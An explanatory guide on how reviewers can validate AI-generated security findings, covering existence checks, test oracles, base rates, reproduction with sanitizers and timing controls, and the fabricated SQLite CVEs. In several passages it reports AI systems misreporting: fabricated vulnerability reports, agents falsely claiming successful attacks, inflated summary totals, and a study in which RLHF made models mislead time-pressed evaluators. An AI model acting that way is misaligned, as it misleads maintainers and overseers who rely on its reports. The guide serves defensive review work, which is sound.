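# Validating AI-generated findings that reviewers cannot interpret, and checking summary reports from automated analysis

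## What a finding claims, and why it can look like nonsense

AI systems now search software for security flaws, work on open problems in mathematics and break old ciphers, and they produce results faster than people can read them. Each result is a *finding*, a single, specific claim by an automated system, such as that a program has a flaw at a given place. A reviewer must decide whether the finding is real and what to do about it, but it may look like nonsense even to a reviewer who is an expert in the subject.

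A reviewer can validate a finding without understanding it if someone can turn its claim into a test whose outcome does not depend on the explanation. If an AI system outputs two factors of a large number, a reviewer can check them by multiplying, however the system found them. Computer-checked proofs work the same way. Security findings are messier, but a reviewer can often run the program on the file that supposedly breaks it and see whether it crashes. That test shows only whether the program crashes, so someone who understands the program must still judge whether the crash matters, to whom, and how to fix it.

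### The five claims inside a security finding

The example used throughout is an invented finding about an image parser, the part of a program that turns a picture file into pixels. In the file format it reads, each picture has a palette, which is a short table of colours, and each pixel is a one-byte number that selects a colour from the table. An AI system reports that the parser never checks these numbers against the length of the palette. If the palette holds 16 colours and a pixel has the value 200, the parser reads memory well past the end of the table and treats whatever is there as a colour. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read.

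That finding contains five claims: the code it describes exists, the fault occurs when the code runs, an attacker can reach the fault, it crosses a security boundary, and it is new. Any of them can be true while the next is false.

Suppose the parser contains the unchecked lookup but always sets aside room for 256 colours, however few the file fills in. A one-byte number cannot exceed 255, so entry 200 is an empty slot inside the table, and the missing check causes no fault. Language models readily report faults in harmless code like this. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models given harmless code still produced vulnerability reports.

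Now suppose the table really does have 16 slots. A small test program that calls the lookup function with the value 200 triggers the bad read every time. But before the lookup runs, the full parser rejects any picture whose pixel values exceed its palette, so no file that an attacker could send can trigger the bad read. *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) describes a trap set by the maintainer of Little CMS, a library that handles colour profiles for images. The maintainer added a comment warning of a possible overflow above code that a check elsewhere already protected. Within days people sent in "high importance" reports of the imaginary flaw, none with steps to reproduce it. Even a *proof of concept*, an input or script meant to trigger the reported fault, does not by itself show that an attacker can reach the fault. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by the developer who writes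 as defnull, describes one that called an internal function directly and so bypassed the safeguards that normally surround it.

Without the check, an attacker can email a victim a picture that makes the victim's image viewer read past the palette and paint a few pixels in odd colours. The colours come from the viewer's own memory and appear on the victim's own screen, so the attacker learns nothing. This is a *bug*, which is any fault in a program, but not a *vulnerability*, which is a fault that lets someone cross a security boundary. If a website uses the same parser to make thumbnails of uploaded pictures, the bug becomes a vulnerability, because the odd colours encode fragments of the server's memory and now go back to the stranger who uploaded the file.

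Testing is least able to settle the claim about the boundary. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a flaw that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *cve criteria*, guidance for deciding which flaws in that community's software belong in the catalogue, quotes a similar definition and adds that the decision involves judgement. That decision depends largely on the threat model, a project's statement of which attackers and which uses it defends against. Two other reports that defnull received described the software's behaviour accurately. A web server would hand out the system's account file if somebody had first placed a link to it in the public folder, and forged cookies could run commands on a server if the signing key had already leaked. Both attacks require an earlier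 breach unrelated to the software under review. Adventures in Nodeland, written by a maintainer, says that triage, the sorting of incoming findings by whether they are real and how urgent they are, more often than not means explaining that something lies outside the threat model.

Finally, the thumbnail server may leak memory exactly as described, but the maintainers may have fixed it last month. In a similar real case, a malicious colour profile with seven channels could make the Little CMS library read a few bytes out of bounds. The maintainer said that nobody could exploit this, that at worst some programs stopped with an error, and that the reporter had copied the issue from the maintainer's own fix. The issue still received a *CVE*, an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

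A CVE is therefore weak evidence that a flaw is real. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog traced 55 CVEs to a single online repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. A missing CVE is also weak evidence that a flaw is new. Ding and colleagues point to research on "silent" fixes, where developers repair a security flaw without announcing it. A model trained on the code change can present the old flaw as a discovery, and no public record will show that it was already known.

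Maintainers' reasons for rejecting bug reports can be divided in a similar way. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects and grouped the reasons for rejection into incorrect claims, failures nobody could reproduce, misuse of the software, intended behaviour, and matters outside the project's scope. Among rejected reports in which AI had played a part, maintainers cited intended behaviour in about 25% and scope in about 23%, sometimes both. For many of these reports, a test would presumably have reproduced the behaviour without addressing the maintainers' objection.

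A finding can be right on one claim and wrong on another, so anyone who calls a finding "real" needs to define the word. A *true positive* is a finding that is real and a *false positive* is one that is not, so the same batch can give very different counts under different definitions. The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer tool, went through 45 findings from an Anthropic scanning service in November 2026 and judged 41 to be genuine problems but only five to be vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The share of true positives is 91% if "real" means a genuine problem and 11% if it means a vulnerability.

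### Letting a test decide

The claims about fault and reach are the ones that suit an *oracle*, a mechanical test that shows whether the claimed effect occurred, without relying on the explanation. In *ULYSSES*, Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues (2026) treat every finding as a hypothesis and build oracles to test them on web applications. They plant random secrets in the application's files and database, then let an AI agent attack it over the network. The agent can read the source code but cannot directly access the places where the secrets are stored. If it submits the right secret, the attack worked, even if its explanation is wrong. For attacks that take over the server, the evidence is a connection from the server to a listening program that the agent's own machine cannot contact, so the agent cannot fake the connection.

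A reviewer can use the same method on the thumbnail server by putting a known string in its memory, uploading the suspicious picture many times, and searching the returned thumbnails for the string. The reviewer does not need to follow the argument about palettes.

A negative result counts for much less. In *AXE*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present a system that tries to confirm reported flaws by exploiting them, and they state that a failed attempt does not disprove the report. On a benchmark of 40 real vulnerabilities, the system exploited 12 (30%), so anyone who treated its failures as refutations would have wrongly dismissed the other 28.

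### What reviewers call nonsense

Reviewers use the word for at least three different things, and they call for different handling.

Some findings are fabricated. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine one that curl received. It named a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen, and included an invented debugger session and register contents. Ding and colleagues distinguish such fabrications from the false positives of older scanning tools, which flag harmless code because their rules are too broad or they lack context. A fabricated finding looks carefully reasoned, so a quick read often won't expose it. Debating the explanation is pointless because it describes nothing real. Instead, the reviewer looks up the function, asks for a working proof of concept, and closes the report if neither turns up.

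Other findings are real but badly explained. The image parser might leak memory because it misreads the palette's length from the file, while the AI system attributes the leak to the missing check on pixels and proposes a patch that does nothing. Such errors are common. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes even in reports the maintainers had confirmed as valid. The problem is not limited to AI, since across the whole study maintainers rejected 59% of the technical claims that were explicitly AI-generated and 55% of the rest. The reviewer should therefore test the effect before the diagnosis, because the effect can be real even if the explanation is wrong.

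Some real findings contradict what the reviewer expects. While testing its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. An attacker could crash the machine over the network, but only by sending a number marking a position in the data stream that was both before one point and after a later one. Described this way, the bug sounds like a hallucination. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* explains that integer overflow makes it possible.

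OpenBSD compared two positions *a* and *b* by subtracting them and checking the sign of the result, stored as a signed 32-bit number. Such a number can hold values from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, and anything larger wraps round to the negative end. In this example, the two points are 1,000 and 2,000, and the attacker sends *s* = 1,000 + 2³¹.

- *s* − 1,000 is 2³¹, one more than the largest value that fits. It wraps to −2³¹, which is negative, so the code treats *s* as coming before 1,000.
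- *s* − 2,000 is 2³¹ − 1,000, which fits and is positive, so the code treats *s* as coming after 2,000.

Both conditions hold, and the machine crashes. A reviewer who reasoned with ordinary numbers would have rejected the finding for a sound reason that does not apply to this code. Expertise misleads the reviewer in a case like this, so it is sensible to run the test before judging the finding and, if the machine does crash, to look for the wrong assumption in one's own reasoning. All three kinds of finding can provoke the same reaction on a first reading, so that reaction is a poor guide to which kind the reviewer is looking at.

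### Dismissing a real finding, acting on a false one

A reviewer who dismisses a real finding leaves users exposed to a flaw that somebody has already found and that others may find too. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues against people who urge curl to disregard anything that involves AI, because ignoring a real vulnerability over how it was found leaves users vulnerable.

A finding can be dismissed without anyone deciding whether it is real. Of 160 AI-discovered reports in Liu and colleagues' study that maintainers closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict. Of those, 71 had drawn no follow-up comments, and nobody knows how many were real. Rules against floods of bad reports can also keep a finding from being assessed. Apple capped the number of reports a researcher may have open at once, and the Italian company Bynario then said that the cap had blocked its report of a flaw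 giving full control of a Mac (Leong, 2026, *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*). Apple replied that researchers can ask for a higher limit and that it had contacted Bynario and was reviewing the findings (凤凰网, 2026, *因AI生成大量低质漏洞报告，苹果限制安全研究人员漏洞提交数量*). A cap like this could delay the report of a real flaw, though at that point Apple had not confirmed that this one was real.

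The opposite error is to act on a false finding. This wastes work, and a wrong repair can also do damage. One of the 45 findings that curl received in November proposed a patch that would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability the finding warned about.

### Summary reports

Most people who make decisions about an automated analysis don't read every finding. They read a *summary report*, a text or set of totals that condenses many findings or records. The report can introduce new errors because it makes claims that no single finding contains.

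Suppose an AI system is told to scan the whole image library, and its summary reads "60 vulnerabilities, 12 critical, all file formats covered". Twenty of the 60 might be the same palette fault, reached through twenty different file formats. The model might have assigned the "critical" ratings itself, with no human review. The scan might have stopped halfway through the formats, and checking the 60 findings one by one would not reveal that. So the summary can mislead even if every finding is accurate. Its total can also be right by luck, if false findings offset missed ones.

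Real summaries contain the same kinds of claim. The email that delivered curl's 45 findings had "45 security vulnerabilities" in its subject line, but the maintainers confirmed only five. According to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, an earlier report on curl, generated with Mythos in May 2026, gave the extent of the search as 178,000 lines of code. Reproducing a crash or confirming a vulnerability can't verify that claim about coverage.

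Totals from different places may not count the same thing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* compares the more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic reported through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing other organisations' software, with the 126 that had led to published CVEs. The larger figure counts claims, while the smaller one counts catalogue entries. A finding may have no entry because it is false, but also because it is a bug and not a vulnerability, it duplicates another finding, or nobody has got to it yet, so the gap is not a false-positive rate of over 99%.

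## What a reviewer can tell from reading a report

A few minutes of reading can show that a report describes code that does not exist, which saves the reviewer from testing a made-up flaw. Confirming that a flaw is real still requires testing, which is slow. Stenberg says assessing one report to curl takes hours to days. He also quotes a calculation by Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having security engineers sort those findings, at half an hour each, would cost $128,000.

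### Checks that take minutes

The reviewer first finds the software version that the report names, because everything else in the report depends on it. The reviewer opens that version's source code and looks for the file, function and line that the report cites. If the report cites a patch, the reviewer checks that the patch exists and changes the code in question. The reviewer then checks that quoted outputs, such as a crash log or a debugger session, fit the program. For example, if a crash log for an image parser points to line 900 of a file that has 600 lines, the log did not come from that version of the parser.

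JFrog, the company that found 54 invented CVEs among 55, used much the same method. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) examines six of them in detail. Each describes a *use-after-free* in SQLite, a small database engine that many other programs contain. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory after releasing it.

| CVE | What the advisory cited | What JFrog found in the source code |
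|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | A function called exprComputeOperands in version 3.41 | SQLite's developers added that function in mid-2025, after version 3.41 |
| CVE-2026-51297 | A function called jsonBlobEdit in version 3.41.0 | The function arrived in a later version |
| CVE-2026-51296 | Lines 3555 and 3575 of a file | The file has 2,706 lines in version 3.41.0 |
| CVE-2026-51300 | Two lines that supposedly delete data wrongly | One is a comment and the other allocates memory |
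| CVE-2026-51303 | A fix in version 3.51.3 | The file in question did not change between 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 |
| CVE-2026-51304 | A deletion function that takes one argument | The real function takes two |

A reviewer can make these comparisons without knowing how SQLite manages memory. JFrog's researchers went further, though a reviewer short of time could have stopped at the comparisons. In the first case, for example, the researchers found that the function reported to free memory only puts a number back on a list for reuse, so there is no freed memory to misuse.

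A failed check deserves a second look, because a report may describe real code under the wrong version number. *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite* (Nair, 2026) is a ticket about the third CVE in the table, opened for Fedora, a Linux distribution that includes SQLite. The maintainer Petr Khartskhaev saw that the reported version, 3.41, did not contain the code, but found it at the cited lines of the latest version, 3.53.4. He then read the code and saw that the function returns immediately each time it frees the memory, so it never uses that memory again. The supplied test did not reproduce the fault either, and Khartskhaev closed the ticket less than five hours after Nair opened it. If the code had been faulty, a reviewer who stopped at the version number would have dismissed a real flaw.

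Passing the checks proves even less. In July 2026 the moderator of oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, received four reports that seemed to come from an AI system with little human supervision. Solar Designer (2026), in *Wasm OCI Image Fetcher Bearer Realm SSRF Bypass*, points out that two of them mentioned attached files but had none, and that one gave a sending date nine days too early. But the commit cited in that report (a recorded state of the program's source code) did exist, which surprised the moderator. An AI system with access to the source code can cite it correctly and still be wrong about what the code does.

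Reviewers can make some checks without the source code. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes one developer's practice of asking how an attacker would obtain whatever the report takes for granted, such as a leaked key. In that developer's experience, AI invents such conditions most often when asked for vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. Searching earlier reports can also settle a case. *From Reviewers’ Lens* (2025) reproduces a submission to HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for many organisations. Reviewers closed it as spam because it reused a demonstration that was already public.

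Berger adds warning signs that work for published CVEs, such as no mention on the project's own security page, no link to a code change, and blank or contradictory product details. These signs are of little use for a fresh report, because the project has had no chance to list a new flaw and there is no fix to link to.

### How far the invented flaws travelled

The first CVE in the table reached several government databases before anyone made these checks. MITRE, the non-profit that issued the identifier, published it on 27 July 2026, and copies appeared the same day. NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database, carried the invented description with a note that the database had not yet assessed it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, had the same text and marked the severity as pending. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302*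 (2026), an automated record from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, dates from 15:41 UTC. Twenty minutes later, an automatic import created *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026), a ticket at Red Hat, the company behind a widely used version of Linux.

Khartskhaev closed the Fedora ticket at 13:12 the next day and named the online repository the invented advisories came from. The verdict did not reach the other databases. A little over an hour later, the Dutch record for CVE-2026-51302 gained a severity score, and that night it gained links to 21 products. By the evening of 29 July it had 20 revisions, and its status was still "valid".

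Severity scores made the flaw look more credible. Berger reports that Red Hat first scored it 10.0, the maximum, and lowered this to 7.6 a day later. But a score measures how bad a flaw would be if the description were true, and Berger notes that no step in the system requires a proof of concept or a reproduction. The US database used to analyse incoming CVEs by hand, but largely stopped in February 2024 because of a surge of reports. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, describes an honour system in which organisations that issue CVEs for other people's software mostly trust whoever asks for one, because they often lack the money, software or information to check.

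SQLite's developers learned of the CVEs from outsiders. Hipp (2026) wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* on 29 July that a random sample had turned up no valid ones, and later added that MITRE had never contacted the project. MITRE withdrew the CVE on 31 July, four days after publishing it.

Even then, some copies survived. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) displays "10.0 Critical" above the notice that nobody should use the record. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, still carried the invented description and a score of 7.5 after it changed on 1 August. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51296*, which covers another of the six, includes a statement that the flaw is fictitious and does not affect the company's products, but still opens with "A flaw was found in SQLite."

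On 29 July, a reviewer who looked up CVE-2026-51302 could have found it in at least four public places. The entries were all copies of one text that nobody had verified, so finding several should not have made the reviewer any more confident than finding one.

### Why style stopped being a guide

JFrog also ran the advisories through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and it flagged them as likely AI-written. This is evidence against the advisories only if AI-written reports are usually false, and at curl that changed within months.

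curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019. Six years in, bagder, the account name that Stenberg uses, posted the totals. Of 520 reports, 78 were confirmed vulnerabilities (15%), 104 described ordinary bugs, and 11 were "AI slop", a common term for worthless AI-generated text. The other 327 did not apply for various other reasons. Most reports to curl were therefore useless as bug reports before AI had much to do with them.

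The fabricated report with the invented debugger session arrived in May 2025. It concerned HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic, and included a proof of concept and instructions for setting up the test. Stenberg was new to such reports and spent far too long on it, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave in February 2026. By the time of the talk, Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing real security flaws had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. In the slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg puts slop at 30–70% of submissions but acknowledges that the exact rate is hard to assess.

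The slides also list signs of an AI-written report, including excessive politeness, flawless English, capitalised titles, many bullet points and great length. Many slop reports did look like this, but so could a report from someone who had used AI well. In October 2025, curl's maintainers finished going through 809 possible issues from two AI scanning tools and fixed the roughly 15% that were real problems, according to Stenberg (2025) in *Daniel's week*, October 17. In one week that December, the project received six reports, two of them clearly slop. The same week, Stenberg (2025) noted in *Daniel's week*, December 13, that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

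curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) presents this as an attempt to reduce the flood. The bounty had paid from $500 to $10,000 depending on severity, and Stenberg suspected that the top prize was the reason every report called its flaw critical. The project also left HackerOne, tried taking reports through GitHub and email, and went back to HackerOne in March without the payments.

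The reports changed after that. daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) gives a confirmed share of 15–16%, with reports arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them using AI. The confirmed share had returned to its starting level, even though AI use had gone from rare to nearly universal. In October Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all made with some help from AI and typically accurate. Reviewers can still easily recognise the AI's style, but it cannot help them separate the real reports from the rest when every report has it.

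Most of the remaining mistakes are about how a bug affects security. By Stenberg's count, about 43% of the reports to curl in 2026 were "just a bug", rising to 80% of the 45 reports in the November batch. Existence checks cannot catch this error, because the code and the fault are both real.

Better models probably explain more of the improvement than the end of the bounty does. In early February Stenberg saw signs that stopping the payments might not make much difference. The maintainers of QEMU, a program that imitates one computer inside another, saw a sharp change in their bug statistics around March, which they link to AI models becoming better at diagnosing security problems. In an informal poll by Stenberg, developers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend as curl.

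Not every team saw this improvement. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, from May 2026, quotes an engineer at GitHub whose team was still receiving many reports that had no proof of concept or described attacks that failed when checked. GitHub responded by requiring a working proof of concept with every submission. Reviewers elsewhere can't assume that the share of reports confirmed at curl applies to the reports they receive.

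### Long reports and tired readers

Better reports are harder to judge by reading, and they take longer to read. Stenberg (2025), in *Daniel's week*, December 27, mentions a 736-line report. In September 2026, Bennée (2026) writes in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that QEMU's maintainers also find slop harder to identify than before. He adds that they have had to debate how much effort to spend on suspect reports, for fear of missing genuine ones. One person filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes.

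Bennée's main example is a report of nearly 4,000 words about migration, the process of moving a running virtual machine from one host to another. It includes a program written to trigger the fault. It takes a while to work out the report's simple point, which is that the receiving program shuts itself down if someone tampers with the data in transit. Bennée finds the text persuasive but cannot tell whether the fault is critical, and expects that a migration specialist will have to decide. The length hides what the specialist needs to know, which is who could tamper with the data and what they would gain. Bennée asks reporters to cut speculation about causes and to propose a patch, since a patch often makes the issue clearer than pages of description.

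There is experimental evidence, though from older models, that persuasive machine output misleads people who have little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained language models by rewarding answers that people rated highly. They then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers to reading questions, and the programs they wrote, were correct. The training made the models more convincing but not more accurate. After it, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs.

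Those figures don't apply to a maintainer in 2026, who works with different models, knows the code and can take days. The mechanism might still apply, because someone who reads vulnerability reports for hours is also short of attention. The evidence on security reports from 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of maintainers' own accounts, including admissions of error. The maintainer who writes Adventures in Nodeland admits to having been too trusting and is now much harder to convince.

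### Why the base rate matters

How much a reviewer should read into a report that seems unintelligible depends on the *base rate*, the share of findings from a given source that turn out to be real. Suppose that 30% of real reports and 60% of false ones strike the reviewer as unintelligible. Both percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration. If *b* is the base rate, the chance that an unintelligible report is real is

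0.30*b* / (0.30*b* + 0.60(1 − *b*)).

If 15% of reports are real, roughly curl's rate in April 2026, then 1,000 reports include 150 real ones, of which 45 seem unintelligible, and 850 false ones, of which 510 seem unintelligible. About 8% of the reports that seem unintelligible are therefore real (45 out of 555). If only 4% of reports are real, roughly curl's rate during the worst of the slop, that share falls to about 2% (12 out of 588).

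A report that the reviewer understands is more likely to be real, but perhaps not as likely as one would expect. On the same assumptions, it is real about 24% of the time at the higher base rate and 7% at the lower. An unintelligible report from the source with the higher base rate is therefore slightly more likely to be real than a clear one from the other source, so knowing where a report came from can be more useful than knowing whether it makes sense to the reviewer.

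An existence check is more useful than either if it removes many false reports and few real ones. Suppose it rules out 400 of the 510 unintelligible false reports in the first example and none of the 45 real ones. Of the 155 reports that remain, 45 (29%) are real. The reviewer still doesn't understand them, but now has good reason to test them.

The base rate can differ greatly between sources reporting on the same software. In the repository that JFrog examined, it was one in 55. Hipp told readers they could probably assume any new CVE against SQLite was fake, which made sense that week because dozens of made-up ones had just appeared. It would be a poor rule for a report from someone whose earlier findings had proved correct.

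Reviewers can use their trust in the reporter as one way to estimate the base rate. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that an outside researcher can do little to help maintainers sort real findings from false ones unless they already trust the researcher. In Valsorda's view, an inbox of reports from strangers is about as noisy as the raw output of a language model. Shubham Shah, a security researcher interviewed by Help Net Security, complains that some organisations treat a researcher with ten years of good reports like somebody with no record, and take far longer than before to review legitimate findings.

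Low base rates also make it tempting to close any report the reviewer doesn't understand. In the first example, closing every unintelligible report would be right more than nine times out of ten, but it would discard 45 of the 150 real reports. Stenberg's February slides list rejecting real reports as a risk of the flood. Solar Designer accepted that the four reports to the mailing list might have some substance, but doubted that anyone would want to spend time finding out, and asked the sender to stop writing.

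None of these maintainers identifies a valid report that a project closed as AI noise, so their accounts give no measure of how often this happens. The nearest case is the one real bug in the repository that JFrog examined. Coopersmith wrote on 31 July that MITRE seemed to have rejected all the entries. If the real bug's entry was among them, it disappeared along with the fabricated ones.

A wrongly closed report is likely to stay hidden unless the researcher who sent it objects. HackerOne now lets AI agents close clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates, and its *Navigating the AI Wave* explains that a comment from the researcher sends such a report back to a person.

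## Reproducing a security finding and checking the reproduction

A reviewer reproduces a finding by making the reported effect happen again under conditions the reviewer controls. A reproduction can appear to succeed when there is no flaw and fail when there is one, so much of the work is setting up a test that can distinguish the two cases.

### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the report about the image parser has passed the quick checks, and the reporter has attached an image file that supposedly triggers the bad read.

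The reviewer begins by writing down the effect that would confirm the finding. "The parser misbehaves" is too vague, because almost any odd output would fit it. "The parser reads past the end of the palette while decoding this file" is precise enough to test. Writing this down in advance makes the reviewer less likely to mistake an unrelated crash for the predicted one. Reports rarely include this information. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, collected more than 470,000 published proofs of concept and found that only 0.8% of the reports they analysed described how to recognise success.

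The reviewer then builds the exact version named in the report, with the same build options and settings, in a clean, isolated environment. This is usually a virtual machine or a container, which keeps a program and its files separate from the rest of the computer. A clean environment prevents leftover files or earlier tests from affecting the result. Isolation protects the reviewer's machine, since the proof of concept comes from a stranger and could be an attack.

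Next, the reviewer runs the proof of concept with a *memory-error detector*, also called a sanitizer, as the oracle. The detector adds checks to the program at build time, and these stop the program at the first bad access and report where it happened. The decoded picture would be a poor oracle, because the bad read may cause no crash and only a few odd colours.

Even a memory-error detector can miss an out-of-bounds read. Detectors commonly mark a strip of memory on either side of each object as forbidden. A pixel value of 200 may point past that strip into another object that the program is allowed to read, in which case the detector reports nothing. A value of 16 is a better test because the palette's 16 colours are numbered 0 to 15, so entry 16 lies just past the end, inside the forbidden strip.

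If the detector does report a bad read, the reviewer runs controls to find out whether the reported cause produced it.

| Run | Expected result if the finding is right | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The suspicious picture, on the reported version | A bad read just past the palette | The finding may be false, or the test may be faulty |
| The same picture with every pixel value below 16 | No bad read | The fault does not depend on the pixel values |
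| The suspicious picture, on a version with the missing check added | No bad read | Something else causes the fault |
| A small program that contains a known bad read | A bad read | The detector is not working |

The last run matters most when the first one finds nothing, because without it the reviewer can't tell whether the parser is sound or the detector wasn't turned on.

The reviewer then shrinks the input by removing one part at a time, restoring any part whose removal makes the fault disappear. A photograph with millions of pixels may be reduced to a single pixel and a short palette, which makes the cause much easier to see. After each removal, the reviewer checks that the fault still occurs at the same place in the code, because a damaged picture can crash the parser for an unrelated reason.

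Finally, the reviewer records the version, build options, settings, input files, commands, full output and number of runs, including runs in which nothing happened. Another person should be able to repeat the test from this record alone, and it is worth having somebody try. Sajadi and colleagues followed the written instructions that their system, AXE, produced for its 12 successful attacks. The instructions worked in 11 cases. In the other case, AXE's log contained the right commands, but the written instructions gave different steps that did not work.

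### Oracles for other kinds of fault

A memory-error detector can't show that a website reveals private files, because a program can do that without any invalid memory access. The usual test for unauthorised reading is to plant a secret and check whether the attack retrieves it. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt describes a case without a planted secret. An AI agent appeared to have read a server's password file, but a quoting mistake in its command had made it read the file on its own machine. Password files look much alike across machines, whereas a random string stored only on the server would have exposed the mistake.

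The kind of evidence a validator requires also affects which errors it makes. To confirm that an attacker can read any file on a server, it can require either one request that returns the password file or a script that returns whichever file the validator names. According to Dolan-Gavitt, the single request lets through more false findings, and the script causes the validator to miss more real ones. A reviewer with a long queue might use the script to decide which findings to handle first, then try the single request on those that fail.

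### A timing test and its controls

Some attacks reveal no secret that a tester could check for. In *database injection*, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and the visitor writes text that adds instructions to the command. Even when this works, the page may show nothing from the database. A tester can instead inject an instruction that makes the database pause, then time the reply.

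The AI agent must give Dolan-Gavitt's validator two requests, one meant to pause the database for 1 second and the other for 5. The agent can adapt the requests to the website, for example by encoding the text in the form the site expects. The validator, which contains no AI, then sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time.

Suppose the page normally takes 0.2 seconds to answer. If the injection works, the replies take about 1.2 and 5.2 seconds, a difference of 4 seconds. But a busy server could produce the same difference by chance, and an agent could produce it by choosing one fast page and one slow page. The slides describe only the basic comparison, so a reviewer should add some controls:

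- Send each request five times, in random order. If the delays have nothing to do with the requests, the chance that the five "5-second" replies are the slowest five of the ten is 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five things from ten.
- Keep the two requests identical except for the number, so that the agent can't pass off two different pages as one.
- Try pauses that the agent did not choose. A pause of 0 seconds should give a reply after about 0.2 seconds, and a pause of 3 seconds should give one after about 3.2.
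- Send the same number as plain text that the database will not treat as an instruction. If the delay remains, the website itself may be reacting to the number.
- Repeat the test on a version that keeps visitors' text separate from the database commands. The delay should disappear.

The reviewer should look for a delay that grows in step with the number, but the difference need not be exactly 4 seconds. If the database runs the pause once for each of three records, pauses of 1 and 5 seconds become 3 and 15. A server with a 10-second time limit would then cut off the longer reply. If the site keeps a stored copy of the page, a repeated request may return immediately. Any of these could make a real injection look like a false finding.

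Some timing tests include a control. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that its system wrote for the Firefox browser, where a fault made certain conversions from text to numbers needlessly slow. The test ran 200,000 conversions that should trigger the fault, which took 165 milliseconds, and 200,000 ordinary ones, which took 5 milliseconds. The slow conversions still gave the right answers, so an oracle that checked for crashes or wrong results would have missed the bug.

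### Three systems that confirm findings by attacking

AXE and Ulysses (Oke and colleagues) automate much of this procedure for web applications. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a wider range of software. In all three systems, AI agents attempt the attack and a separate check tests whether it worked.

| System | What it starts from | What counts as proof | What it confirmed |
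|---|---|---|---|
| AXE | The type of flaw, its place in the source code, the code itself and a running copy of the application | An effect of the attack, such as a new file, a changed database or data that the attacker should not see | 12 of 40 known flaws |
| Ulysses | The source code and a running copy, with or without the basic facts from a public advisory | One of eight effects, which a program on another machine checks | 10 of 25 known flaws with the advisory's facts, 4 of 25 without |
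| Antiproof | The source code of 50 open-source projects | A new capability for the attacker, such as running code on a deployed copy | 510 of 17,574 candidates |

These rates are not comparable because AXE and Ulysses attacked flaws already known to be real, while nobody knows how many of Antiproof's candidates were real. AXE also ran on GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026, so its 30% rate is weak evidence of what a current system could confirm.

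AXE and Ulysses both did better when given details of the flaw. Without the source code, the type of flaw or its location, AXE confirmed only 4 of the 40. Ulysses did less than half as well without the advisory's facts, although Oke and colleagues ran each condition only once per application, so chance may account for some of the gap. A finding that names a type of flaw and a place in the code may contain enough for an automated attempt to reproduce it, even if the reviewer can't understand its explanation.

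Oke and colleagues also measured how often agents are right when they claim success by their own judgment. On a benchmark of small test programs, only 42% of the successes claimed by their full system were real, compared with 19% of those claimed by a simpler agent. They give the figure with the oracle as 100%, but this follows from the design rather than from measurement, and it holds only if the oracle never accepts a failed attack.

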